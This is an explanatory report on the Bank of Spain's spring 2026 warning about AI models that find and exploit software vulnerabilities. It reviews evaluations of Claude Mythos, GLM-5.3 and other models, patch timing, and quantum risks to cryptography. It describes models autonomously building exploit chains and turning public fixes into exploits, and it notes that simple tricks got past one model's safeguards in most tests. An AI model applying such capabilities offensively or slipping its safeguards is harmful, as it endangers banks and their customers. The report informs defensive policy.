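# The Bank of Spain's May 2026 warning on AI models that find software vulnerabilities

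## The report and what it said about AI

The Bank of Spain (Banco de España) is Spain's central bank and supervises the country's banks together with the European Central Bank (ECB). On 14 May 2026 it published its *Financial Stability Report. Spring 2026*, in which it warned that new AI models could sharply cut the time between finding a software flaw and using it in an attack. Claude Mythos, a model that the American AI company Anthropic had announced five weeks earlier, prompted the warning. The bank asked for international coordination against the risk and wanted firms outside the United States to have access to programmes that use such models for defence.

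### What the Bank of Spain does

Spain uses the euro, so the ECB sets its interest rates, and the governor of the Bank of Spain sits on the council that decides them. The two institutions also divide bank supervision. The ECB has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks since November 2014, when the Single Supervisory Mechanism began. These are generally banks with more than €30 billion in assets, and they include Santander, BBVA and CaixaBank. Bank of Spain staff work in the joint teams that examine these banks, but the ECB takes the decisions.

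The Bank of Spain directly supervises the smaller banks. According to its website, it also oversees non-bank firms, including payment institutions, electronic money institutions, currency exchange bureaux and appraisal companies. It said in a press release of 28 April 2026 that this work aims for a stable financial system, payment systems that function well and a balanced relationship between institutions and their customers (Banco de España, 2026).

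Under this division, the Bank of Spain cannot on its own order Santander to change its cyber defences. It was the ECB that told the main banks in July 2026 to produce a plan against the risks of advanced AI before the end of October, as Europa Press reported in *El BCE exige a la banca un plan frente a los riesgos* (2026).

The Bank of Spain is also responsible for macroprudential policy, which concerns the financial system as a whole rather than any single bank. One of its tools is the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks build up in good times to absorb losses in bad ones. In October 2025, the Bank of Spain decided to raise the buffer from 0.5% to 1% from October 2026.

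### What the Financial Stability Report is for

Many central banks publish a financial stability report, and the Banco de España's comes out twice a year. In its calendar entry for the *Financial Stability Report (Autumn 2026)*, the bank describes the series as an analysis of the risks to the Spanish financial system and of the profitability and solvency of Spanish deposit-taking institutions, looking both back and ahead. The report also sets out the bank's macroprudential measures. It is an assessment, and nobody is legally required to act on it.

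The bank defines a risk as an adverse change, of uncertain probability, that would hamper lending and other financial intermediation and so harm the real economy. It defines a vulnerability as a condition that makes such a change more likely or its effects worse. By these definitions, the war in the Middle East is a risk and Spain's high public debt is a vulnerability. When the bank wrote about AI, however, it used "vulnerability" in the computer security sense, to mean a flaw in software or hardware.

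### The spring 2026 edition

The edition has six chapters and eight boxes (short, separate analyses), and it appeared under the bank's name without individual authors. Daniel Pérez Cid, the bank's Director General for Financial Stability, Regulation and Resolution, presented it on the day of publication. The bank set 29 April as the cut-off date but added a few later items, such as a reference to a 6 May international report on private credit. Its analysts therefore had little more than three weeks to study Mythos between Anthropic's announcement and the cut-off.

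The report discusses AI cyber risk in three places. In the executive summary, the Banco de España gave it one sentence, saying that recent advances "could already be increasing risks" by making flaws easier and much quicker to find and exploit. In Section 5.4, on emerging risks, the bank made a similar point and added that technical change might open a critical gap between attackers' and defenders' abilities. The full argument is in Box 5.3, *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026), which runs to five pages and also covers quantum computing. Elsewhere, the report discusses AI as a market risk, because investors may have overvalued AI companies and because AI may ruin the business of some software firms.

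The bank had already covered cyber risk in a special feature, *Cyber risk* (2024), and in spring 2025 it had examined how cyber attacks could grow into a financial crisis. The 2024 feature defined cyber risk as the probability of cyber incidents combined with their impact, and it counted accidents as well as attacks. Box 5.3 deals only with deliberate attacks, and with what happens to them when software can do much of the attacker's work.

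### Flaws, exploits and patches

Box 5.3 uses a few terms from computer security that a door lock can illustrate. Suppose a manufacturer has sold the same lock to thousands of apartment buildings, and a design flaw lets a person open it without the key. The flaw is a vulnerability. A tool that reliably uses the flaw to open the lock is an exploit. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit, because someone can know that a lock is weak without being able to open it.

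An exploit chain is a series of exploits used in order, each getting the attacker past a different obstacle. In the bank's example, the first exploit gets the attacker into a computer system, the second gains wider rights inside it and the third carries data out. Flaws that look minor individually can do great damage in combination.

A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day vulnerability, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can write a patch. But the patch protects only the systems where it has been installed, and a large organisation may need to test it before installing it on systems that must not stop. The Bank of Spain was concerned about the period when somebody knows of a flaw but the affected systems have not yet been patched.

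### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* (2026), a paper from the Spanish research foundation Funcas. Anthropic presented it as a general-purpose model, so its skill at finding flaws was one use of a wider ability with code. According to the company's account, which the Bank of Spain summarised, Mythos had found many critical zero-day vulnerabilities in operating systems, browsers, multimedia applications and libraries (ready-made code that many programs share), including some that had gone unnoticed for decades. Anthropic restricted access to Project Glasswing, an invitation-only programme it set up so that a small group of organisations, which the bank described as American, could use Mythos to prepare their defences before any wider release.

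### The argument of Box 5.3

The bank did not number the steps of its argument. In order, they are these:

1. AI shortens the time from discovery to exploitation. What the bank found new in Mythos was automation: the model could find flaws by itself and then combine them into exploit chains, which leaves less time before somebody can misuse them. The bank did not want this to depend on one product. Even if Mythos proved no better than its rivals, it wrote, the model would be another step in the steady improvement of tools that criminals can use as well as legitimate users, and other developers would probably produce similar ones.

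2. Shared technology can turn faster exploitation into simultaneous attacks. Banks run on the same operating systems as everybody else and depend on a small number of critical suppliers. A flaw in one of those products is a flaw in every firm that uses it, so quicker and larger-scale exploitation could bring waves of attacks that hit many firms at about the same time. The bank's example was an attack on a critical component of a payment system, which could interrupt transactions across the economy.

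3. Such attacks could damage confidence, funding and profits. Customers may move their money out of a bank they believe to be unsafe, even when they are wrong. Banks may have to spend more on security and pay more for their funding, and companies that suffer repeated attacks may struggle to repay loans. For a systemic episode, one that threatens the financial system as a whole, the bank set a high bar. The attacks would have to be simultaneous, severe and prolonged, and strike several banks or a supplier that many of them use.

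4. Existing rules are sound but rest on older assumptions. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, already requires security policies, regular testing and control of outside technology suppliers. The bank saw no need for a new regime. It did think that the authors of the present rules had a different kind of attacker in mind, with less speed, automation and scale, and that test scenarios and response plans need to catch up.

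5. Authorities and firms should therefore coordinate, widen access and prepare now. The bank proposed the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that monitors the global financial system, as one forum for coordination. It called access to Glasswing or similar initiatives "necessary" for firms outside the United States, and it wanted Europe to develop capabilities of its own. Banks, for their part, should test new software harder and repair flaws faster. The hurry comes from experience: new technology tends to spread quickly, so the period for preparation is limited.

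The second and third steps each depend on the one before. If AI did not speed up attackers, shared software would be no more dangerous than it was in 2025. A faster attacker would still have to break into banks one by one if they all ran on different systems. The Bank of Spain wrote "could" at nearly every stage, describing a scenario without estimating the probability of the whole chain. The better testing and faster repairs it recommended would be worth having even if the worst case never happened.

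The Bank of Spain noted that defenders can use the same models, for example to find flaws while a system is still at the design stage, but it called the balance between attack and defence uncertain. It also saw a difficulty in using AI for repairs, because banks would have to make decisions faster than they are used to, about fixes whose technical quality they might not be sure of.

On its own, the Bank of Spain can do little of what it recommended in Box 5.3. Anthropic chooses whom to invite to Glasswing, the FSB works through its members, and the ECB makes the final decisions about the largest Spanish banks.

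### Two reservations

The bank attached two cautions to its argument, one of them about the evidence. When it wrote, the only information on Mythos came from Anthropic, and nobody had fully and independently validated what the model could do. The bank added that the announcement might be partly "commercial positioning" in a very competitive market. This weakens the first step of the argument, that AI speeds up exploitation, more than the others. The bank based that step on a developer's description of its own product and a general expectation that models will keep improving, whereas it cited academic studies for the claim that cyber attacks can drive money out of banks.

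Later in Box 5.3, the Bank complains that AI developers are disclosing less. Their average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT compile to measure disclosure, had fallen to 41%, 17 points lower than in 2024. Supervisors therefore have less information for checking a claim like Anthropic's than they had two years before.

In its conclusions, the bank also cautioned against alarm, writing that there was "no evidence of an immediate systemic threat" from models such as Mythos or from quantum computing. This is compatible with the sentence in the executive summary, since risks can rise without yet threatening the whole system, but the emphasis is different. Neither the executive summary nor section 5.4 names Mythos or mentions the lack of independent validation, so a reader who stopped before Box 5.3 would miss the doubts that qualify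 the warning.

### The presentation to the press

The slides for 14 May, Pérez Cid's *Informe de Estabilidad Financiera de primavera de 2026* (2026), barely cover AI cyber risk. Only one of the 47 slides mentions cyber risk, in one line that lists it among the emerging risks and another about how cyber incidents affect reputation and liquidity. None mentions Mythos. By comparison, three slides cover limits on mortgage lending.

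Reuters nevertheless made AI its story of the day. Aguado's *Bank of Spain calls for access to advanced AI tools* led with the call for wider access. It also reported a statement by Pérez Cid, not included in Box 5.3, that the bank had discussed the risks of the new AI models with Spanish lenders. He did not elaborate, and the article does not say which banks took part, when they met or whether the supervisor asked them to do anything. The article first calls Glasswing a protective AI model, but later correctly describes it as a limited-access programme linked to Mythos.

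Some of the Spanish coverage focused on subjects other than AI. AHE's *Resumen de prensa del 15 al 17 de mayo de 2026* (2026), a press digest from the Spanish mortgage association, opens with the bank's finding that limits on high-risk mortgages would delay young people's home purchases and increase their spending on rent. A mortgage association would naturally put that first, so the digest is weak evidence of what the Spanish press in general emphasized.

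## The time between finding a flaw and exploiting it

The Bank of Spain begins its argument with speed, crediting Mythos in Box 5.3 with "drastically reducing the time between identification and potential malicious use". That phrase can describe two periods, and a bank can do far more about one than the other.

### Two intervals

The first interval is the time between an attacker finding a vulnerability and having a working exploit for it, while no patch exists. The flaw is then a zero-day. A bank that uses the software cannot repair it and can only limit the damage, for example by dividing its network so that an intruder in one part cannot reach the rest.

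The second interval runs from the release of a patch to an exploit that works against anyone who has not installed the patch. Security specialists call a flaw at this stage an N-day, because the public has known about it for some number of days. Attackers can compare the software before and after the patch to see what the maker repaired, and work back to the flaw.

The bank's wording fits the first interval, between discovery and attack. The sentence follows a passage about zero-day vulnerabilities, and the bank mentioned the same delay again when it later compared AI with quantum computing. It did not separately discuss the time from patch to exploit anywhere in the box. Yet its advice to shorten repair times helps most in this second interval, when there is a patch to install. The best measurements from 2026 also concern this interval.

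### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical bank installs every patch 30 days after its release. If attackers need 20 days to build an exploit from the patch, the bank is exposed for 10 days, from day 20 to day 30. If they need one day, it is exposed for 29 days.

The exposure is the installation time minus the exploit time, or zero if the bank installs the patch first.

| The bank installs the patch after | Exposure if the exploit takes 20 days | Exposure if the exploit takes 1 day |
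|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 10 days | 29 days |
| 20 days | 0 days | 19 days |
| 11 days | 0 days | 10 days |
| 2 days | 0 days | 1 day |

The bank gains nothing by patching in less than 20 days against the slow attacker. Each day it cuts from its patching time reduces its exposure to the fast attacker by a day, and it must install the patch within 11 days to get back to its original 10 days of exposure.

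The figures in the table are for attackers who start work on the day of release. With open-source software they can often start earlier, because the developers put the fix in a public code repository before they release it. If an exploit is ready 18 days before the release, the bank that patches after 30 days is exposed for 48 days, and a bank that patches on the first day is still exposed for 18 days.

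Zero-day vulnerabilities are even worse. If an attacker uses a flaw for 60 days before the software's maker learns of it, the bank cannot shorten that period by improving its patching. To break into an exposed bank, the attacker still has to choose it as a target, reach the vulnerable system and avoid detection.

### What Anthropic reported in April

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model. The researchers placed a program and its source code in a container, a closed-off software environment with no internet access, and gave Mythos a short instruction that essentially asked it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report with a demonstration. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a final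 copy filtered out reports that were true but trivial.

The oldest flaw Mythos found this way was a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, could already find flaws but could seldom turn them into exploits. In March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, it produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos did so 181 times in the same experiment.

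The target in that comparison was easier than a real browser. *Firefox 147*, by hugobowne, describes the formal version of the test, in which the model receives 50 categories of crash and works on the engine by itself. The test leaves out the browser's sandbox, a barrier meant to keep a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer.

The most direct evidence for the first interval is a case from FreeBSD, another operating system. Mythos found a 17-year-old flaw there and wrote an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of the server. It took several hours and had no human help after the initial request. Carlini and colleagues also reported that the model took hours to write exploits that expert penetration testers (people hired to break into systems) estimated would have taken them weeks, though nobody timed the testers on the same task.

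In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs much of the internet, Mythos found a number of flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network. Linux's several layers of defence kept it from exploiting any of them remotely, even after several thousand scans. It did write exploits that give full control of a machine to someone who already has an ordinary account on it.

Outsiders could check little of this in April. More than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports so that it could later prove it had held them. Its contractors had reviewed 198 reports by hand and given exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Anthropic also published a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and safety. According to harshitrathod's (2026) summary, *claude mythos cybersecurity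 capabilities*, Mythos solved every challenge in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The perfect score meant that the exercises had become too easy to measure the model's ability.

### Which outside tests the bank could have read

The bank's remark that only Anthropic had published information on Mythos was already out of date by the cut-off of 29 April.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had already published the results of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview. McCann (2026) covered them in *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* on 15 April, two weeks before the cut-off. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results for two kinds of test. In the first, a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete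 before April 2025.

The second kind of test is closer to a real attack. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attacker who is already inside must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not finish a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems.

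The simulated networks had no active defenders and few of the tools companies use to detect intruders, and setting off alarms did not count against the model. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. A large bank should be well defended, so the test supports the Bank of Spain's claim about automation much better than any claim about the danger to Santander or BBVA.

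A second outside account came from Mozilla. On 21 April, Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) reported that early access to Mythos had helped the organisation identify 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Mozilla was working with Anthropic, so this was not an independent test, but the number came from the people who had to fix the vulnerabilities.

The bank was wrong that only Anthropic had published anything. AISI had tested part of the model's ability, under conditions that favoured the attacker, though the bank was right that nobody had "fully and independently validated" the model. Leaving out AISI's test made the bank's evidence look weaker than it was and its suspicion of "commercial positioning" look stronger.

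AISI published more results on 13 May (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*), the day before the bank's report came out and too late for the cut-off. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. Anthropic had kept improving the existing model in between, without releasing a new one.

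### Whether older models could do the same

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was advertising an ordinary improvement, and they had some evidence. Before Mythos, the security researcher Sean Heelan gave two systems a set of tasks that involved exploiting a zero-day flaw in QuickJS, a JavaScript interpreter. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.2 shows how AI can generate real-world cyber exploits*, the system built on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 completed every task, and the one built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 failed only two. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that after Mythos found the FreeBSD flaw, an independent security company got the older Opus 4.6 to exploit it too, though a human had to guide the model.

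These results show that AI was writing exploits before April 2026, but not that the older models were as good as Mythos. Heelan gave his systems a flaw to start from, and the security company supplied guidance that Mythos had worked without.

Two academic benchmarks allow a fairer comparison because every model gets the same flaws. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported the results in May. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, has 41 old flaws in the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. Mythos ran code of its own choosing in 21 of them. No other model did so with the standard set-up, though one did for two flaws with the help of specially built software. ExploitGym, led by several universities, is broader, with 898 flaws and two hours allowed for each. Mythos exploited the intended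 flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. The testers had switched off some security protections for ExploitGym, so the comparison between models is more informative than the totals.

It would be hard to read a tenfold difference as an ordinary step.

 

### From patch to exploit

Before these models, defenders usually had weeks to install a patch. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, 2026). In 2023, a public exploit for the Citrix Bleed flaw took about two weeks to appear. The security company Mandiant analysed 25 such flaws in 2020 and found that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

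Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, then measured how long AI needs to build an exploit. They gave several models 18 recent security fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, along with copies of the engine from before and after each fix. Mythos Preview built working exploits for eight of the flaws. The first took just under an hour, and all eight took roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8, a publicly available model whose safeguards the researchers had turned off, built exploits for two.

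They repeated the exercise with 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, which is harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code. Mythos again produced eight complete exploits, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. No other model they tested produced one. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos could trigger 13 of those 14. A bank that uses such ratings to decide which patches can wait may therefore be delaying the wrong ones.

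The Firefox part of this study has the same weakness as the April test, since it used the engine without the rest of the browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a later experiment by the research group Epoch AI that did not have this weakness. The experiment used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anybody can download an open-weight model, run it privately and remove its safeguards.

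Mozilla puts security fixes into its public code before it ships them, and describes them there as ordinary improvements. *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a test in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and whatever was public on the day of that version's release. They told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped and gave no further help. The goal was to build a web page that steals a file from the computer of anyone who opens it. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

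Each attack took the model between 12 and 48 hours, according to the Russian news item *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). To escape the sandbox, the model also had to find an unpublished flaw, which it found anew each time, so the attack combined an N-day with a zero-day. Mozilla fixed the flaw in Firefox 159 on 27 October. The same approach failed against Chrome, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on it.

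Firefox users are comparatively well protected because the browser downloads its own updates. For the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied, the median time from public code to release was 19 days. Microsoft's automatic service for company-managed Windows computers typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's machines, and it forces a restart on day 11. If an exploit takes half a day to write, a machine that restarts on day 11 is exposed for ten and a half days. Many business systems wait weeks or months for patches.

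All the 2026 times come from laboratories, not from criminal attacks. Xiao and colleagues point out that writing the exploit is one part of an attack. Attackers also need time to find targets, deliver the exploit and evade detection. But writing the exploit used to be the part that required the scarcest skills.

### Whether other models caught up

The Bank of Spain expected other developers to produce similar tools. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a comparable model for a small group of companies. By mid-May, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos.

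AI models' cyber abilities were improving faster across the field. AISI tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, so it could not tell whether the two models had started a faster trend or were exceptions.

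OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse customers and monitor how people use their models, so open-weight models are a better measure of how these abilities spread to criminals. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.6, compared with $46 with Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, also open-weight. AISI cautioned that its finding did not predict whether open models would match the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made in the spring.

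GLM-5.3 arrived a month later. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because it thought the model was so capable at hacking. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities. That was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored below both on ExploitBench.

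In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. That puts it level with the best closed models of March or April, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos. However, according to Z.ai's figures in noze's *GLM-5.3*, the model solved 105 tasks in the two-hour version of ExploitGym, while Mythos Preview had solved 157. The two sets of tasks differ slightly in size, but not enough to explain the gap.

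In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote on 29 September that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview had arrived. They judged that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious users could do. Simple tricks got past the safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic sells a competing closed model and has an interest in this conclusion, but Epoch AI's Firefox experiment a month later also supported it.

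By December an open-weight model had gone further. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose weights became public in November, with the successor Anthropic released in June. The models performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones, though neither completed the hardest network.

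The bank's prediction therefore came true quickly. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. If GLM-5.3 counts as such a model, Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start of less than five months.

### Finding, repairing and installing

Defenders used that time to find and fix flaws. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla's developers credited both more capable models and their own better methods of directing them and filtering the results. An organisation that only has access to a model should therefore not expect the same numbers. Fasano and colleagues counted more than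 10,000 vulnerabilities that Project Glasswing participants had found in critical software.

As of April, the makers of the affected software had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities Mythos had found. Part of the delay was deliberate, because Anthropic had human specialists check the most serious reports before sending them, to avoid overwhelming the volunteers who maintain much open-source software. The maintainers then have to understand the report and write, test and release a fix. Anthropic allows them up to 135 days before it publishes the details.

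The bank must then find out which of its systems contain the software, test the patch and install it without interrupting payments. The developer jyn argued in *a year to fix security* that AI can now find and fix flaws faster than any human, and that deploying the fixes is the hard part left. This fits the worked example, where the bank controls only the installation time.

The Bank of Spain also worried about the quality of repairs, on which there is less evidence. The 89% agreement on severity concerns the reports and does not measure whether fixes written by AI are sound. Repairs to memory errors are easy to check because a tool can automatically detect whether the error still occurs. Logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in somebody without permission, are harder to check because the program does nothing that a tool would recognise as wrong. Carlini and colleagues said that they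 could not validate logic flaws nearly as well. A patch can also remove a flaw but stop a payment system from working, which a bank will discover only by testing the patch on that system.

Every published fix also gives attackers a hint about the flaw it repairs. If AI helps Mozilla publish 423 fixes in a month, attackers can use AI to study all of them. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months to protect people who are slow to update, but the changed code alone was enough for GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's researchers recommended that developers ship fixes sooner after publishing them, and that they avoid simultaneously publishing fixes for flaws that an attacker could chain together. Mozilla has already moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule.

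### Who gains more

The Bank of Spain called the balance between attack and defence uncertain. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) was more hopeful. It argued that the industry had previously fought attackers to a draw, by making exploits expensive because it could not eliminate them, and that defenders now had a chance to win "decisively". Carlini and colleagues also expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run. They compare AI with fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as some people had feared, but they are now a standard tool of defence. Carlini and colleagues allow, however, that attackers could have the advantage during the transition.

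The evidence differs between the two intervals. Where no patch exists, AI can favour defenders if they get a capable model first and look for the flaws before anyone else does. Firefox is the best example, but it has a well-funded developer, early access to Mythos and automatic updates. Much of the software in a bank has none of these advantages.

Once a patch is public, attackers have gained more than defenders. The time they need to exploit the flaw has fallen from weeks to hours in the laboratory, while the time organisations take to install patches has not fallen nearly as much. Most banks are at a disadvantage because they install other companies' software and cannot decide when a fix appears in public code. They have more control over the programs they write themselves, which they can search for flaws with AI before putting them into use, as the Bank of Spain recommended.

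Strong barriers still work. GLM-5.3 could not break Chrome, and Mythos Preview could not exploit the Linux kernel over a network. Carlini and colleagues distinguish these barriers from protections that only make an attack tedious, which they expect to lose much of their value because a model can keep repeating tedious steps. Xiao and colleagues would rather reduce the number of flaws by rewriting critical components in programming languages that prevent most memory errors. Rewriting a large system takes years, and a bank that runs old software from a supplier must wait for the supplier to do it.

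## Cryptography, quantum computing and AI

In the second half of Box 5.3, Banco de España warned that quantum computers could one day break some of the cryptography that banks use to keep data secret and prove their identity. It expected the effects to be limited in the short term but thought they might eventually go further than those of AI. Replacing this cryptography is much harder than patching a flaw in a program, because everybody who relies on it has to switch.

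The bank presented AI and quantum computing as separate threats with separate timetables. Since July 2026, however, AI models have found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography without using a quantum computer.

### Public-key cryptography

A symmetric cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt a message. The most widely used symmetric cipher is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). A customer and a bank's server that have never been in contact must first agree on a key without an eavesdropper learning it.

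Public-key cryptography solves this problem with a pair of mathematically related keys. The bank publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret. Anybody can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The bank can also sign a document with its private key, and anybody can check the signature with the public key.

RSA is one of the main public-key systems. In a small example, a bank picks the prime numbers 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with a second number, 3. To send the number 4, a customer calculates 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The bank raises 31 to the power of its private key, 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, the number the customer sent. An eavesdropper who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key. Real RSA keys commonly use a product of more than 600 digits, and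 nobody has published a practical way to factor one with an ordinary computer.

Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a different problem. The private key is the number of times the owner adds a point on a curve to itself, and the public key is the resulting point. Finding the private key from the public key is called the discrete logarithm problem. Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys that give similar protection.

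When a customer opens a bank's website, the browser checks a digital signature to confirm that the site is genuine, and a symmetric cipher then protects the traffic. Organisations also use elliptic curves to authenticate software updates, log staff in and give administrators access to cloud servers, according to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026). A thief with the right private key could impersonate a bank or sign a malicious update. Banks have other safeguards, however, and can sometimes reverse a fraudulent payment, which is generally impossible on a blockchain.

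### How the bank compared the two threats

The bank set out its comparison in a figure:

| | AI | Quantum computing |
|---|---|---|
| Maturity | High | Low to medium |
| Possible effect on cyber security | Faster, automated discovery and use of flaws, but also better defences | Disruption of current cryptography, mainly in systems that have not moved to post-quantum standards |
| Time frame | One to three years | Medium to long term |
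| Probability | High | Medium to low |

The Bank of Spain did not quantify the probabilities for AI or quantum computing. It rated AI's as high because the tools are cheap to adopt and run on existing equipment. Quantum computing still depends on technical milestones and years of investment. The bank listed obstacles including errors, energy costs and extreme operating conditions.

The AI column does not mention cryptography. Elsewhere in the box, the bank notes that attackers might use flaws in software libraries to forge certificates or decrypt private communications. These flaws are programming errors and do not affect the underlying mathematics.

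### The two papers from March 2026

The bank thought the quantum threat had become more credible because of two papers published in March. Both concern Shor's algorithm, a 1994 method that would let a large enough quantum computer factor RSA numbers and solve the discrete logarithm problem. They estimate how large that computer would have to be.

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which are very prone to errors, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one reliable "logical" qubit. Babbush and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, estimated that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would take 1,200 to 1,450 logical qubits. That would require fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates.

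The version of the attack with more logical qubits would take about nine minutes once the attacker sees the public key. It needs 70 million of the operations that take up most of the time. At 10 microseconds each, plus a 50% allowance for overhead, these take about 18 minutes, but the attacker can do half of the work before seeing the key.

These figures assume superconducting qubits that make one error per thousand operations and connect only to their four neighbours on a flat grid. Google has demonstrated such hardware on a much smaller scale. The researchers withheld their circuits (the exact sequences of operations) to avoid helping attackers. Instead they published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders check a claim without seeing the secret behind it. The proof covers the size of the circuit for the main calculation and its results on 9,000 random inputs, but not whether anybody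 will be able to build the machine.

Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, studied computers that hold individual atoms in place with laser light. These computers are slower, but their atoms can be moved, which allows more efficient error correction.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes |
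| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 12,000 | 264 days |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 | 10 days |
| Cain and colleagues | 2,048-bit RSA | About 102,000 | 97 days |

An attack that takes ten days is too slow to interfere with a payment in transit, but it could still work against a key that a bank keeps for months, or be used to read messages recorded earlier.

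Cain and colleagues assumed an error rate of about 0.1% and one millisecond for each round of error checking. A recent experiment took several milliseconds per round on a smaller system. The paper's two fastest estimates also require many operations to run in parallel, which researchers have tested only in small simulations. Existing atom-based machines have performed error-corrected operations on up to 500 qubits. Experimenters have trapped 6,100 atoms at once, but without using them to compute. Cain and colleagues are all affiliated with Oratomic, a quantum computing company, and so have an interest in the approach looking feasible.

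For elliptic curves, Cain and colleagues used the circuit sizes from Babbush and colleagues, so a mistake in those sizes would affect both papers, and neither independently confirms the other.

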